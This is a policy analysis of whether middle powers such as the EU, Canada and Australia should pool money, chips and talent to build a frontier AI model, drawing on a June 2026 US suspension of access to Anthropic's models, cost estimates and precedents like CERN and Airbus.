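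The case for the blueprint is weaker in the two worlds with a small gap. A country could download or cheaply buy a model almost as good as the best one, and would gain more from using it than from helping to build another. *The Race Worth Winning* (Leicht and Ball, 2026) recommends this course regardless of the gap, arguing that middle powers can compete, and even lead, at adapting frontier AI to their governments and economies. A joint project could still produce useful models if the gap were small, but protecting members from being cut off would be a poor reason to fund it.

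Members would most need their own model in Chokepoint World, but it would also be hardest to build there, because the frontier would be moving away from them quickly, the leading companies would have learned to block distillation (training a weaker model on a stronger one's outputs), and the United States would be enforcing its chip controls. Building a model is worthwhile in this world only if the project reaches the frontier and can stay there. Winter-Levy suggests that the best bet for some middle powers is instead to hold a position in the AI supply chain that makes the United States reluctant to cut them off.

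Joint building looks best where the gap is large but progress is slow. Foreign suppliers would still have something worth withholding, the partners would have time to catch up, and a finished model would keep its value for longer. This may be one of the less likely combinations. Winter-Levy notes that the two variables are linked, because progress driven by ever more compute tends both to be fast and to favour the leading country.

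### The June 2026 episode

In November 2025 the danger of losing access was mostly hypothetical, and one of the incidents Abecassis and colleagues could cite was an ordinary cloud outage. A much better test of that danger came seven months later.

In April 2026 Anthropic gave about 50 organisations Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding security flaws in software, so that they could repair their systems before attackers had similar tools. On 2 June it offered the model to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). The countries included Australia, Canada, France, Germany, India, Japan and South Korea, according to a Financial Times report cited in Glenbrook's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries*. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider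 Release* (2026) reported that ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, was about to become the first EU body with access.

A week later, on 9 June, Anthropic released two new versions of the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was available to everyone, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small number of trusted partners.

On 12 June, Anthropic received an export control directive suspending access to both models for any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. The company could not check nationalities in real time, so it switched both models off for all customers. Its other models kept working, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Foreign partners who already had Mythos Preview presumably kept it.

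The cause was a report by Amazon researchers, who had got past Fable 5's safeguards and made it identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic replied that the flaws were minor and that weaker models could find them too. The use of export controls surprised lawyers. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5* describes it as the first known time the United States had used these powers in this way. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, points out that export controls exist to regulate transfers across borders, but the model's weights had stayed in the United States and foreigners were using it over the internet. It is not settled whether that counts as an export.

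On 26 June the Commerce Department let a list of American organisations use Mythos 5 again. The same day, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners whose participation it had disclosed to the government. Winter-Levy writes that the government barred a public release, while OpenAI, in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), and Sobhan, in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (2026), say the government requested the limit. OpenAI complied, but objected that this kind of process should not become the long-term default because it keeps the best tools from users, including "global partners".

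The government lifted its controls on Anthropic's models on 30 June, and access returned on 1 July. It later removed the limits on GPT-5.6 as well. In exchange, Anthropic had agreed to report malicious activity and to work with the government on standards and releases for future models, according to a letter quoted in Hindustan Times' *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models, restoration begins tomorrow*. But on 30 June Anthropic was still discussing access to Mythos 5 for its international partners, as Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports. Months of bargaining over terms and the American order both delayed ENISA's access, according to Techzine.

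The episode supports premise 2 quite strongly. Friendly countries lost access to the best public model within hours, without notice, over a matter that did not involve them. When Washington relaxed the rules for Mythos 5, it gave priority to American organisations. Having two suppliers would not have helped much, because both companies answer to the same government and both had their newest models restricted in late June.

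The interruption was also fairly mild. Fable 5 was gone for less than three weeks, Americans lost it too, and customers abroad could still use Anthropic's previous model. Those customers lost the difference between the best model and the second best, which is a nuisance for most businesses but could be serious for someone defending a power grid against an attacker with better tools. The harm from another interruption would depend on the size of that difference, Winter-Levy's frontier premium, at the time.

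The reason for the shutdown would also apply to a joint project. A model that finds software flaws worries security agencies in Paris and Tokyo as much as in Washington, and a member might well demand that the partnership withdraw its model after a similar report. But the members would take part in that decision, under rules they had agreed beforehand. That would improve on June 2026, but how much depends on the voting and oversight rules that the blueprint leaves out.

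### Using less foreign AI

Premise 3 treats holding back as a national choice, but governments can also hold back selectively. They might let civil servants use an American model to translate documents and write software, but keep it away from tax records and weapons. They would lose some productivity in the sensitive areas and very little elsewhere. Abecassis and colleagues respond that, in the sensitive areas, citizens cannot opt out of the tax office or the public hospital the way private firms can change suppliers, so dependence is worse and the temptation to go without is stronger. They also mention a worse possibility, in which AI replaces most human labour and countries without frontier AI cannot take part in whole industries at any price. Selective restraint would then be very damaging, though this scenario requires far more capable AI than the rest of the argument does.

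In *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI*, Negele, Juijn and colleagues (2025) describe almost the same choice for Europe: deep dependence on foreign AI or economic and strategic marginalisation. Two of them also signed the blueprint, so this is not independent support. Their recommendation is much more modest: the president of the European Commission should commission a report on how to prepare for AGI. One can accept that Europe faces this choice and still think that a joint frontier project is not the obvious next step.

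According to Chatham House, aligning with a superpower can be the most rational option for a state with acute security threats or limited technical capacity. A country that already relies on American troops takes on less new risk by relying on American AI than other countries would.

### Open models and fast followers

Many people who accept the first three premises reject the fourth. They think middle powers should use open-weight models or support a fast follower, a developer that stays a fairly steady number of months behind the frontier. Abecassis and colleagues concede that this may be enough for many commercial uses, but they raise four objections.

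The first objection is that some open models' licences restrict how they can be used. Meta, for example, forbids most military applications of Llama. This gives defence ministries good reason to check the licence, but it is a problem with particular licences, not with open models in general. The second, stronger objection is that as open models become dangerous enough to worry security agencies, governments in the leading countries will press developers to stop publishing them, and open models will fall further behind closed ones.

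The other two are economic. The high fixed cost of training favours a few winners, and large investments by Amazon and others suggest that investors expect durable advantages. Followers earn less, run their economies on weaker tools and need subsidies year after year. If AI systems begin to do much of the research, the leaders could gain a permanent advantage. All of this also applies to a joint project unless it reaches the frontier. The blueprint's main examples of reaching near-frontier performance for less money are DeepSeek and Mistral, which Leicht classes as fast followers.

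The blueprint's table puts open models more than six months behind closed ones, while a text box says that some open models nearly match closed ones in certain capabilities with a lag of only three months. Both can be true, since a model may catch up in mathematics sooner than in long programming tasks. But both figures date from 2025. In June 2026, Anthropic forecast that many other AI companies would have models of Mythos's class within 6 to 12 months. That forecast includes closed developers, so open models could take longer. For the capabilities that governments are most likely to restrict, it is safer to plan on a lag of at least six months than on three.

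Leicht makes a better argument against fast followers, which is that they are not worth a large national effort whether or not the United States keeps the best AI to itself. If it does, a follower is of little use, because the secret frontier is far ahead and the follower can no longer distil the leading models or even observe what they do. It will also lack the leaders' internal coding agents, which speed up building the next model. If the United States does not restrict access, importing the better foreign model is cheaper, and the money would do more good spent on adoption.

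The weak point is that a government has to decide before it knows which case it is in, and the reality may fall between the two. This happened in June 2026, when the United States withdrew the best models and then restored them, while older ones remained available throughout. A follower model six months behind would have been a good substitute for many users during those weeks. Having one might also improve the terms on which a country buys access. Hindustan Times' *Digital swing states* argues that middle powers that pool their capabilities could credibly threaten to switch to open-weight models if Washington restricted access, and so get better offers. The threat works only if the alternative is tolerable, though it need not be the best.

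A follower model is therefore a kind of insurance against losing access to foreign frontier models. Let *p* be the share of the time that those models are unavailable, *F* the yearly value of the members' own follower, and *O* the yearly value of the best open-weight model they could download instead. As a substitute during interruptions, the follower is worth *p* × (*F* − *O*) a year. If good open models keep appearing, *F* and *O* stay close and the follower is worth very little, however often the US government interrupts supply. If developers stop releasing them, as Abecassis and colleagues expect, *O* falls further behind *F* each year and the follower becomes valuable.

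This supports a modest programme that keeps a team and some chips ready and can grow if open models become scarce, but not spending on the scale of a frontier laboratory. Leicht reaches a similar conclusion, accepting that projects behind the frontier weaken American leverage a little, provide secure models for uses that don't need frontier capabilities, and allow a government to train on confidential data. Leicht would encourage such projects through ordinary economic policy and reserve a big joint project for trying to reach the frontier.

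The two sides are closer on that last point than they look. Abecassis and colleagues say the investment is not all-or-nothing, since even a failed attempt would leave behind trained people, good data and useful infrastructure. But they add that only frontier-competitive models would reduce the members' exposure to dependency and weakness. If so, the case for the partnership rests on premise 5, that the members can build such models, and not on the by-products. Leicht roughly estimates that building them would cost $500 billion over four years.

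## Whether pooled money and computing power could reach the frontier

Abecassis and colleagues expect a frontier model to cost billions of dollars by 2028, and the infrastructure behind it tens of billions. Leicht estimates that a whole organisation would cost $500 billion over four years. The estimates differ partly because Abecassis and colleagues price individual items, and partly because the frontier has advanced considerably since November 2025.

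### One training run and one cluster

The blueprint projects costs by taking a 2025 price and multiplying it by a fixed factor every year. For the leading training run, it starts at $480 million, the price for Grok 4, and multiplies by 2.4, the yearly growth in the cost of the largest runs from 2016 to 2024. For the leading cluster, it starts at $3 billion, the cost of the hardware behind xAI's earlier model Grok 3, and multiplies by 1.9.

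| Billions of dollars | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading training run | 0.48 | 1.15 | 2.8 | 6.6 |
| Leading cluster, starting from $3 billion | 3 | 5.7 | 10.8 | 20.6 |
| Leading cluster, starting from $7 billion | 7 | 13.3 | 25.3 | 48.0 |

The last row is not in the blueprint. It starts from $7 billion, the hardware cost of xAI's whole Colossus cluster in March 2025 according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, which is also the blueprint's source for the 1.9. This starting point more than doubles every later figure.

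A training run is estimated to cost much less than a cluster because the estimate includes only the cost of the part of the hardware's life that the run uses up. A developer that rents its chips pays roughly that amount, but one that wants its own chips, as the blueprint recommends, has to buy the whole cluster first.

Abecassis and colleagues acknowledge that these numbers are rough. They note that the figures are not annual budgets, that a leading company may carry out several such projects a year, and that Anthropic's chief executive expected single training runs to cost $5–10 billion by 2026.

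The cluster projection was already far too low by late 2026. The largest AI data centre by computing power is now Colossus 2 in Memphis, with about 1,475,000 H100 equivalents and 1,246 megawatts of computing equipment, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI (2025) put the typical cost of such sites at $29 billion per gigawatt of total power, which includes cooling and is 20–50% higher than the power of the computing equipment alone. At that rate, Colossus 2 cost roughly $43–54 billion. Even if a quarter of that went on buildings and cooling, the hardware cost more than $30 billion, compared with projections of $5.7 billion for 2026 and $20.6 billion for 2028. A site this large can run many jobs at once, so the comparison exaggerates the error somewhat. But Epoch AI reports that the record for computing power at one site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. That is 3.3-fold growth a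 year, and cheaper chips offset only part of the resulting rise in cost.

Total spending by the big technology companies makes reaching the frontier look harder than it is. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, puts the combined planned capital spending of Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft at $720–740 billion for 2026. Leicht considers this a misleading comparison because those companies need enough computing power to serve billions of people.

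The model developers' spending is more informative. OpenAI's president testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, triple the 2025 figure, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of the year. Anthropic had the leading model for part of that time. Both sums include the cost of serving customers, so building the models cost less. Competing at the frontier in 2026 therefore took a compute budget somewhere in the low tens of billions of dollars a year, and the amount was rising. Anthropic also took in $16.3 billion from customers in those six months, whereas a joint project would have no customers at first and its members would have to pay the full cost.

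### How much the members could pool

The blueprint's chart shows the other six G7 countries with a combined 79,000 H100 equivalents, about a fourteenth of the American total. These totals are too low because the underlying dataset covered only 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity in March 2025, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers*. The true figures were probably five to ten times as high, or roughly 400,000 to 800,000 for the six countries.

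The lower end is more likely. The dataset covers government machines much better than company ones (it includes about half of Meta's capacity and none of Apple's), and public supercomputers probably make up a larger share of the total in Europe and Japan than in the United States. The chart's figures are also out of date, since Colossus 2 alone now has more computing power than the chart shows for the United States.

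*Compute Forecast*, from the Europe 2031 scenario project on Europe and AI, estimates that Europe has about 5% of the world's AI compute and will have about 2 gigawatts by the end of 2026. OpenAI alone had 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. Governments couldn't simply pool Europe's 2 gigawatts, because companies own most of the hardware and already use it.

Governments have more say over public machines. Abecassis and colleagues list Germany's Jupiter supercomputer, with 24,000 chips, a French machine due in 2026, and five planned EU "gigafactories" with at least 100,000 chips each by 2027. If the gigafactories used Nvidia's Blackwell chips, each equivalent to roughly 2.5 H100s, 500,000 chips across the five sites would equal about 1.25 million H100s, a little less than Colossus 2 has today.

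Pooled computing power could still be enough to train one very good model. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* reports that from 2019 to 2025 the largest company-owned clusters had about ten times the performance that the largest training runs needed, so a cluster a tenth of the size could, in principle, have handled the final training run. According to the blueprint, existing and planned capacity would probably be enough to produce frontier models in the next few years, but keeping up would take significantly more investment.

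Leicht objects that the low training costs quoted for Chinese models such as DeepSeek's cover only the final run. They leave out other costs, including the later stages of training, which have become much more expensive since 2025, and the computing power that a developer's own coding agents use. A project that budgeted only for the final run would have to get everything right the first time.

### Leicht's budget and the Center for Future Generations' plan

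Leicht calls the $500 billion an informed guess that should be right to within an order of magnitude. In 2024, the Center for Future Generations had already estimated the cost of a European "CERN for AI" for the three years from 2025. Its plan is a useful comparison because it includes its assumptions and would employ about as many people as Leicht's project.

| Item | Leicht, four years ($ billion) | Center for Future Generations, three years (€ billion) |
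|---|---|---|
| Chips, networking and data centres | 275–300 | 24.5 |
| Rented computing power | 25 | – |
| Energy and grid | 13 | 1.5 |
| Buying existing AI companies | 25 | – |
| Staff | 65 | 4.5 |
| Foreign AI agents | 3 | – |
| Political compensation | 80 | – |
| Other operating costs | – | 1 |
| Total | 486–511 | 31.5 |

Chips account for most of the difference. The European plan calls for 200,000 Nvidia GB200 superchips, which contain 400,000 Blackwell chips in total. Leicht wants about 3 million Blackwell-class chips, 7.5 times as many, and also budgets more per chip. Three million chips, with their buildings and networks, would cost about €184 billion at the European plan's unit costs.

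Recent deals suggest that Leicht's price is high. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes $34.5 billion of debt to buy just over a gigawatt of Google's chips for Anthropic, and another $15.2 billion to build 1.43 gigawatts of data centres for the company. Together, that is about $45 billion per gigawatt of computing equipment, or $30–38 billion per gigawatt of total power, which includes cooling and other overheads. At that rate, Leicht's 5–6 gigawatts of total power would cost $150–225 billion, or more if the companies also put in their own money. Leicht deliberately adds a premium because a new organisation would lack experience building data centres and would have to compete for scarce chips. Without the premium, the whole budget would be about $360–440 billion.

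Leicht's project may order too little computing power to reach the frontier. Epoch AI cites outside forecasts that OpenAI and Anthropic will each reach 5–6 gigawatts by the end of 2026, and OpenAI expects more than 10 in 2027. Leicht's project would take four years to get the capacity that the leaders were due to have within months. It would need less because it would have few users to serve at first, but that saving seems unlikely to make up for three or four years of the leaders' growth.

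Two smaller items in the budget also look doubtful, though neither changes the total much. The $3 billion that Leicht sets aside for electricity would power the finished data centres for only about a year at the price the European plan assumes. The budget also allots $10 billion for 150 senior researchers, but at $5–8 million a year each, they would cost at most $4.8 billion over four years.

The $80 billion for political compensation would pay for cheaper electricity for households and industry, payments to regions that host data centres, and dividends to people the project harms. This is the most debatable cost item. Leicht calls it a package of bribes, but notes that some governments have considered such measures anyway. A finance ministry could reasonably exclude it from the project's cost, but would still have to count it as a cost of keeping voters' support.

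The three sets of figures conflict less than they seem to. The blueprint's clusters for 2026, 2027 and 2028 add up to $37 billion, close to the European plan's figure, and both describe what it would have taken to compete with the largest clusters of about 2025. Leicht describes what it would take to catch up with a leading company from mid-2026 and stay level. The European plan was meant to be competitive by 2026, but its 400,000 chips, equivalent to about a million H100s, would now be fewer than Colossus 2 has at a single site.

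The Center for Future Generations proposes an institution that would run 3 to 10 research programmes on neglected approaches to trustworthy AI, such as systems with mathematically provable safety, instead of trying to beat American companies at their current methods. If the research failed, the institution could rent out its chips. This makes the smaller budget more defensible as research spending, but it is weak insurance against losing access to American models because nobody knows whether any of these approaches will produce a competitive model.

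A broad coalition could afford half a trillion dollars. Spread over four years, that would be about half a percent of the combined output of the EU, Canada and Australia each year, the members Leicht thinks most likely to join. Governments might not need to provide all of it in cash. Lenders accepted 5.75% interest on most of the debt for Anthropic's chips because the chip company Broadcom promised to cover much of any loss, and wanted 8.5% on the part without that promise. Governments could guarantee a joint project's debts in the same way, probably more cheaply. But Anthropic had fast-growing revenue to repay its lenders, whereas taxpayers would owe the money if a joint project never found paying customers.

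In an interview with 80,000 Hours in June 2026, Leicht said that waiting six months would add at least $100 billion to the cost, because chips would be scarcer, the leading companies further ahead and the US government more alert. By that estimate, the project would cost about $600 billion if it started now. The blueprint plans a much slower build-up, with costs that start low and roughly double each year.

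### Who would build the models

The blueprint's figure of 87 of the 100 most-cited researchers comes from Google Scholar profiles, which academics can tag with their fields. On 25 October 2025, Abecassis and colleagues took the 100 most-cited people tagged "machine learning". They do not say how many of the 87 already work outside the United States and China, so the number who would have to move is unknown.

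The count is imprecise in other ways. "Countries other than the United States and China" covers nearly the whole world, including Iran and Russia, which are unlikely to be members. An American at a British university would also count, despite having no home country in the partnership to return to. Total citations favour people with long academic careers, but much of the knowledge a new project needs is recent, unpublished and held within a few companies.

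For that reason, Leicht would recruit mainly from the leading laboratories. Researchers who change employers bring working methods with them, and Leicht calls this a more or less legal form of industrial espionage. This approach may not work for long, because companies increasingly limit what their teams share with each other and use AI systems for work that used to spread knowledge among people.

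Skilled AI staff are expensive. Leicht budgets for about seven founders, with pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars each, as well as 150 senior researchers and 3,000 other technical staff. Those 3,000 staff would cost $40 billion, or $3.3 million per person per year, partly because the project could not offer shares that might rise sharply in value. The Center for Future Generations also assumes 3,000 staff, but at an average of €500,000 a year. Its evidence on retention is mixed. Of the AI researchers who went to graduate school in Europe, 71% still work there and more than 13% leave for the United States.

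If the public mission that the blueprint relies on for recruitment persuaded everyone to accept the European plan's salaries, Leicht's staff bill would fall from $65 billion to about $6 billion. That saving is only about an eighth of the whole budget. Recruitment affects the project's chance of success more than its cost. Abecassis and colleagues themselves cite Meta as a company that had plenty of computing power and data but struggled to reach the frontier, partly because it lacked leading researchers.

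The project would also need AI coding agents, and the best ones are American. Leicht sets aside $3 billion to rent them for the first 18 months, until the project has its own. The American companies might refuse to rent them out, and Anthropic had already restricted the use of its most advanced models for building rival ones. Chinese open-weight agents would be a slower substitute.

### Training in several countries at once

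If each member wants a data centre at home, the project has to decide which work can be spread across sites. Each site can answer users' requests with its own copy of the model, and many experiments can run at separate sites because they don't depend on one another. The large training run is difficult to spread out.

In ordinary training, thousands of chips work on different pieces of data, then combine their corrections to the weights before the next step. For a model with a trillion weights, each stored in two bytes, one full exchange between two sites would involve 2 terabytes, or 16 terabits, and take 16 seconds over a link that carries one terabit per second. If a training step takes 10 seconds, an exchange after every step would more than double the training time. Exchanging updates only every 100 steps would add less than 2%, but the sites' copies of the model would diverge between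 exchanges, and combining them may produce a worse model.

Researchers have made progress with this second approach. In 2023 a Google DeepMind team used a method called DiLoCo to match ordinary training on small language models while sending about 500 times less data between groups of chips. In 2024 the company Prime Intellect used a version of it to train INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion weights, on machines across three continents. Its next model, in 2025, had 32 billion weights and used distant machines for reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from the results. Reinforcement learning suits scattered sites because most of the computing goes into separate attempts at the tasks. However, INTELLECT-1 used thousands of times less computation than the leading runs of 2025, so it is weak evidence about whether a frontier run could work across Europe or between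 Europe and Canada.

The big companies also link their sites. Data Center Richness' *Data Centers 2026* describes training across several buildings and campuses as a growing industry focus and points to Google's clusters around Omaha and Columbus. But each of those clusters is in one metropolitan area and has one owner.

The Center for Future Generations would allow at most five campuses, connected by very fast links, and thinks that a site in every member country would waste too much public money. Each campus would have 40,000 superchips, which the Center considers enough to train models as large as those the leading companies were then developing. Building a few large campuses is probably still the right approach, but with more chips. They could do the main training run, alone or together, while smaller sites in other countries handled experiments and everyday use.

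In distributed training methods like DiLoCo, each site holds a full copy of the model, so no single host country could withhold it from the others. This is a political advantage, but it also gives thieves more places to steal the model from. Linking sites also doesn't relieve a shortage of chips, because the total number stays the same.

### American chips

The project's greatest dependence is on American chips, which Abecassis and colleagues discuss mostly in their notes. One note says that getting enough computing power requires these chips in practice. Another says that the plans for European data centres assume continued access to advanced hardware, much of it sold by American companies, and that reducing this dependence would take separate investment in chip-making. The blueprint does not estimate the cost of that investment.

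No other supplier operates on the necessary scale. Google and Amazon design good AI chips, but they too are American. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026. Huawei is also Chinese, so a partnership that wanted independence from both superpowers would gain little by turning to it.

Like Japan's Noetra project, a joint project could keep using the chips it already had if Washington banned further sales. But as long as the largest sites keep doubling in size every seven months, a project that matched the leader when the ban began would be a quarter of its size 14 months later. Owning data centres at home therefore protects members against a sudden loss of service, but much less against gradually falling behind because they can't buy new chips.

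Leicht points out that a US government that had just restricted Fable 5 over its hacking abilities would hardly welcome the sale of millions of chips to a project that promised to build an equivalent outside its control. American companies and officials have argued for selling chips to China so that it does not develop its own. That argument is weaker for Europe, since few people expect Europe to build a rival to Nvidia in five years if it were cut off. Europe does benefit from Nvidia's desire for many customers and its influence in Washington. American officials also may not take the project seriously until it has its chips, which would make them less likely to block the sale.

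### Chokepoints as a shield or as a bargaining chip

Leicht proposes a "coercion shield" so that the project does not have to rely on being underestimated. American chips depend on foreign suppliers, above all the Dutch company ASML, which makes lithography machines. If the United States stopped chip sales to the project, the coalition would restrict exports of those machines, of raw materials and, with South Korea and Japan as members, of memory chips and other chip-making equipment. The threat is meant partly to give Nvidia, which would lose its supplies, a strong reason to lobby for the sales to continue. The coalition would ask only that Washington leave things as they are, which is easier to grant than a new concession.

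South Korea and Japan have much of the strongest leverage, but Leicht doubts that either would reliably join the plan, because both depend on the United States for their security. With only the EU, Canada and Australia, the shield would consist mainly of ASML and raw materials.

Replying to Leicht in *The Future's Not Set*, guywj argues that ASML gave Europe "almost no real-world leverage" in past negotiations over export controls and attracted more American pressure. The United States can respond in other areas, such as military protection, finance and trade. Leicht acknowledges this risk and names intelligence-sharing and support for Ukraine as possible targets. The coalition would also feel the effects sooner, because a chip ban would affect the project's next delivery, while chipmakers could keep using the lithography machines they already have. A long embargo on those machines would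 eventually hurt both sides, since the project's own chips come from the same factories.

Even if the shield worked, the coalition would have used its strongest assets to protect a project that might fail for other reasons. Leicht calls this an all-in bet. guywj suggests that middle powers first try pooling their chokepoints to demand reliable access to American frontier models. Their combined assets would include ASML, Korean memory, Japanese equipment, Canadian and Norwegian energy, German industrial data and British security expertise. If Washington agreed, the members would save $500 billion. If the coalition fell apart, they would have learned before spending that money that it could not have sustained a larger project.

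Leicht also prefers a bargain for now, though a more commercial one. Countries would host data centres for American developers, which are short of capacity, and ask in return to get the same models at the same time as the American market. The companies would pay for the buildings and would have a reason to lobby against restrictions on supplying the models, because a ban would put them in breach of contract. Leicht thinks a country that could deliver a gigawatt within one to two years would have a good offer.

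Experience with such deals is mixed. Britain's technology agreement with the United States ran into trouble when Washington brought food standards into the talks, and OpenAI backed away from its part, citing copyright rules and energy prices. Leicht therefore advises countries to deal with the companies directly. A promise of equal treatment would not have preserved access to Fable 5 in June 2026, because Americans lost it too. Such a promise protects a country's businesses from falling behind American ones, but it does not protect its government from a general shutdown or exclusion from the most sensitive models.

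Bargaining is still the better first use of the leverage, mainly because a failed negotiation costs far less than a failed project. But bargaining first creates a problem that neither Leicht nor guywj resolves. Leicht would switch to building a model if Washington blocked these deals or restricted chips even for data centres in allied countries, but by then the project could not buy its chips either. Members that want to keep the option of building a model would have to buy some chips early, under their own control, and put them to other uses while they negotiate. Renting out spare chips, which the Center for Future Generations proposes as a fallback, would cover part of the cost.

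## How earlier joint projects divided authority and handled departures

Buying chips early helps a joint project only if its members are still together when the chips arrive. Supporters often cite precedents to show that such partnerships can last. Abecassis and colleagues name CERN, Airbus, the fusion experiment ITER, Intelsat and the Human Genome Project. Taylor and Tan, in *Public AI is the new multilateralism*, recall how European governments pooled capital and talent in the 1970s to compete with Boeing, and want the same for AI. Taylor and Tan don't mention that Britain, which had proposed the aircraft, pulled out before the Airbus consortium existed. Spain left CERN in 1968, and the United States left ITER in 1999. All three projects survived, and the countries later returned.

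The blueprint qualifies these comparisons, mostly in its notes. One note says that no direct precedent exists for multinational frontier AI development, and another says that the older projects would need significant adaptation to be quick enough for AI. The notes do not specify the changes, beyond warning against weak coordination, short-term funding and reliance on bodies not designed for this work.

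### The terms of membership

The CERN column below follows the *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953), as amended in 1971. The ITER column follows the *Agreement on the Establishment of the ITER International Fusion Energy Organization* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2006). Airbus, by contrast, was a consortium of legally independent companies working under an agreement between governments, according to *Introduction. Birth and Affirmation of the Airbus Group (1960s-1980s)*.

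| | CERN | Airbus in the 1970s | ITER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | Members, in proportion to national income | Partner companies, with government money | Europe almost half; six other members share the rest equally |
| Votes | One per member; simple majority for most matters, two-thirds for budgets | 75% majority | Unanimity on total budget, cost shares and new members; otherwise consensus or weighted votes |
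| Site and work | Shared laboratories, with the seat in Geneva | Assembly in Toulouse; each country makes particular sections | One machine in France; members make parts at home |
| Results | Open to everyone | Aircraft for sale | Published after a delay for patents; members license inventions to each other |
| What members may do alone | Run their own laboratories | Build aircraft that do not compete with Airbus | Run their own fusion programmes |
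| Leaving | With notice, once the convention was seven years old | Possible at a review before the launch | After ten years, with the full construction share still due |

A CERN member state must join at least one of the basic programmes but can decline others, and it pays for and votes on only those it joins. A state that joins a programme late must contribute to what the others have already spent on building it, so it saves no money by waiting to see whether the programme works.

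ITER's members mostly contribute equipment, which lets each government spend the money on its own industry. But if one country's factories fall behind, the council needs that country's consent to move the work elsewhere.

Roger Béteille, who managed the Airbus project, gave each company the work it did well. According to Airbus' *Trouble and strife*, the French made the cockpit and control systems, the Germans most of the fuselage, the British the wings and the Dutch the wings' moving parts. In return, the partners gave up the right to build competing aircraft. An AI project with the same rule would have to absorb or close its members' own frontier developers, such as Mistral. The blueprint has no such rule, so a member could fund both the joint model and a national rival.

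### Spain and CERN

Spain joined CERN in 1962 and paid about 3 million Swiss francs a year towards its annual budget of 70 million, according to *Fifty Years of the IMFP and HEP in Spain (1973-2023)* (Aguilar-Benitez, 2023). Spain soon wanted to pay less, and CERN cut its contribution by 50% for 1964, 35% for 1965 and 20% for 1966. The finance committee then rejected a request for a 35% reduction from 1967 onwards, though the council allowed another 20%, according to CERN's *Spain quits*. In the summer of 1968 Spain said it would leave unless its contribution was halved for five years, and it left at the end of the year.

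Spain's stated reason for leaving was cost, because CERN's budget was growing to pay for a new accelerator, the Super Proton Synchrotron (*Plans for Spain to rejoin CERN*, Physics Today, 1982). But Spain had also offered to host the accelerator at El Escorial, near Madrid, and had not been shortlisted. Aguilar-Benitez suspects that this disappointment was partly an excuse for leaving. The 1971 convention, which came into force two years too late for Spain, treats the new accelerator as a separate programme. Under that convention, Spain might have stayed in the existing laboratory without joining the new programme.

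When Spain left, CERN lost about 4% of its income. Three of the leading particle physicists at Spain's nuclear research centre left the country, and some of its doctoral students at CERN stayed abroad. The few physicists who remained in Spain could keep analysing CERN data, with help from a group in Geneva, because CERN is open. Spain returned in January 1983, when CERN's budget had stopped growing. Spain's contribution started at 30% of the normal amount and rose to 83% over six years.

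One CERN member state fell behind with its payments in 1992–93 and again in 2011–12, and in November 2012 it owed 137 million francs. CERN's convention takes away a member's vote once its arrears exceed two years' dues, and lets two-thirds of the members expel it. In 1994 CERN agreed to reduce contributions instead. An organisation that wants to keep a member may find it hard to punish that member for not paying.

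### Britain and Airbus

Airbus is the most encouraging precedent for AI, because its founders also started far behind. *Technological Non-Co-operation*, by Lynch and Johnman, reports that in the mid-1960s the United States accounted for 82% of aerospace output outside the communist countries, Britain for 7.4% and France for 3.7%. Aerospace output was then more unevenly divided than AI compute is today.

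Britain could build both airframes and engines but needed partners for money and markets. It also hoped that cooperation would help it join the European Economic Community, and it wanted the aircraft to use Rolls-Royce engines. Under a memorandum of September 1967, Britain and France each took 37.5% of the work and West Germany took 25%. The French company Sud Aviation led work on the airframe, and Rolls-Royce was to supply the engines.

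American companies had already tried to split the group. In June 1966, Boeing and Douglas proposed to French and German manufacturers that they build an airbus together, without the British. The Germans were enthusiastic, and the French kept the offer in reserve. Lockheed did more damage in March 1968, when it chose a Rolls-Royce engine for its new airliner, the Tristar. A British minister promised the partners that support for Airbus would not weaken, but Rolls-Royce put its money and staff into the Lockheed engine, and work on the Airbus engine nearly stopped. Rolls-Royce also helped set up a company solely to order Tristars, so that Lockheed would have enough customers to start production.

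Boeing then announced a direct competitor. Sud Aviation responded by spending about four months redesigning the Airbus as a smaller, cheaper aircraft, and it no longer promised to use Rolls-Royce engines. British officials argued that these changes released Britain from the memorandum. On 25 March 1969 the British cabinet decided not to take part.

Lynch and Johnman think Britain left mainly because of doubts about sales, especially after Boeing's announcement, and that the loss of the engine guarantee finally prompted it to leave. Rookes, in *Perfidious Albion?*, also rejects the view that Britain acted irrationally or out of hostility to Europe, and stresses pressures that were often beyond its control. The American contract, which went to a company rather than the British government, was very important in both accounts.

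After leaving, Britain kept the work on the wings without paying for the programme, but it gave up its share of the ownership and its say in decisions. Hawker Siddeley had done most of the wings' design work, and the partners doubted that anyone else could take over, so West Germany offered to pay 60% of the wings' development costs. Hawker Siddeley stayed as a subcontractor that could attend board meetings but not vote. The remaining partners chose engines from General Electric, an American company, although the aircraft was meant to free Europe from American suppliers.

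By 1978 Britain had to choose again between Europe and an American partner. Boeing wanted British companies to make the wings and engines for its new 757. In May an MP, Terry Walker, told the Commons that the choice would settle the industry's direction for the rest of the century, according to Hansard. This time Britain chose Airbus, which had just won its first big American order, from Eastern Airlines.

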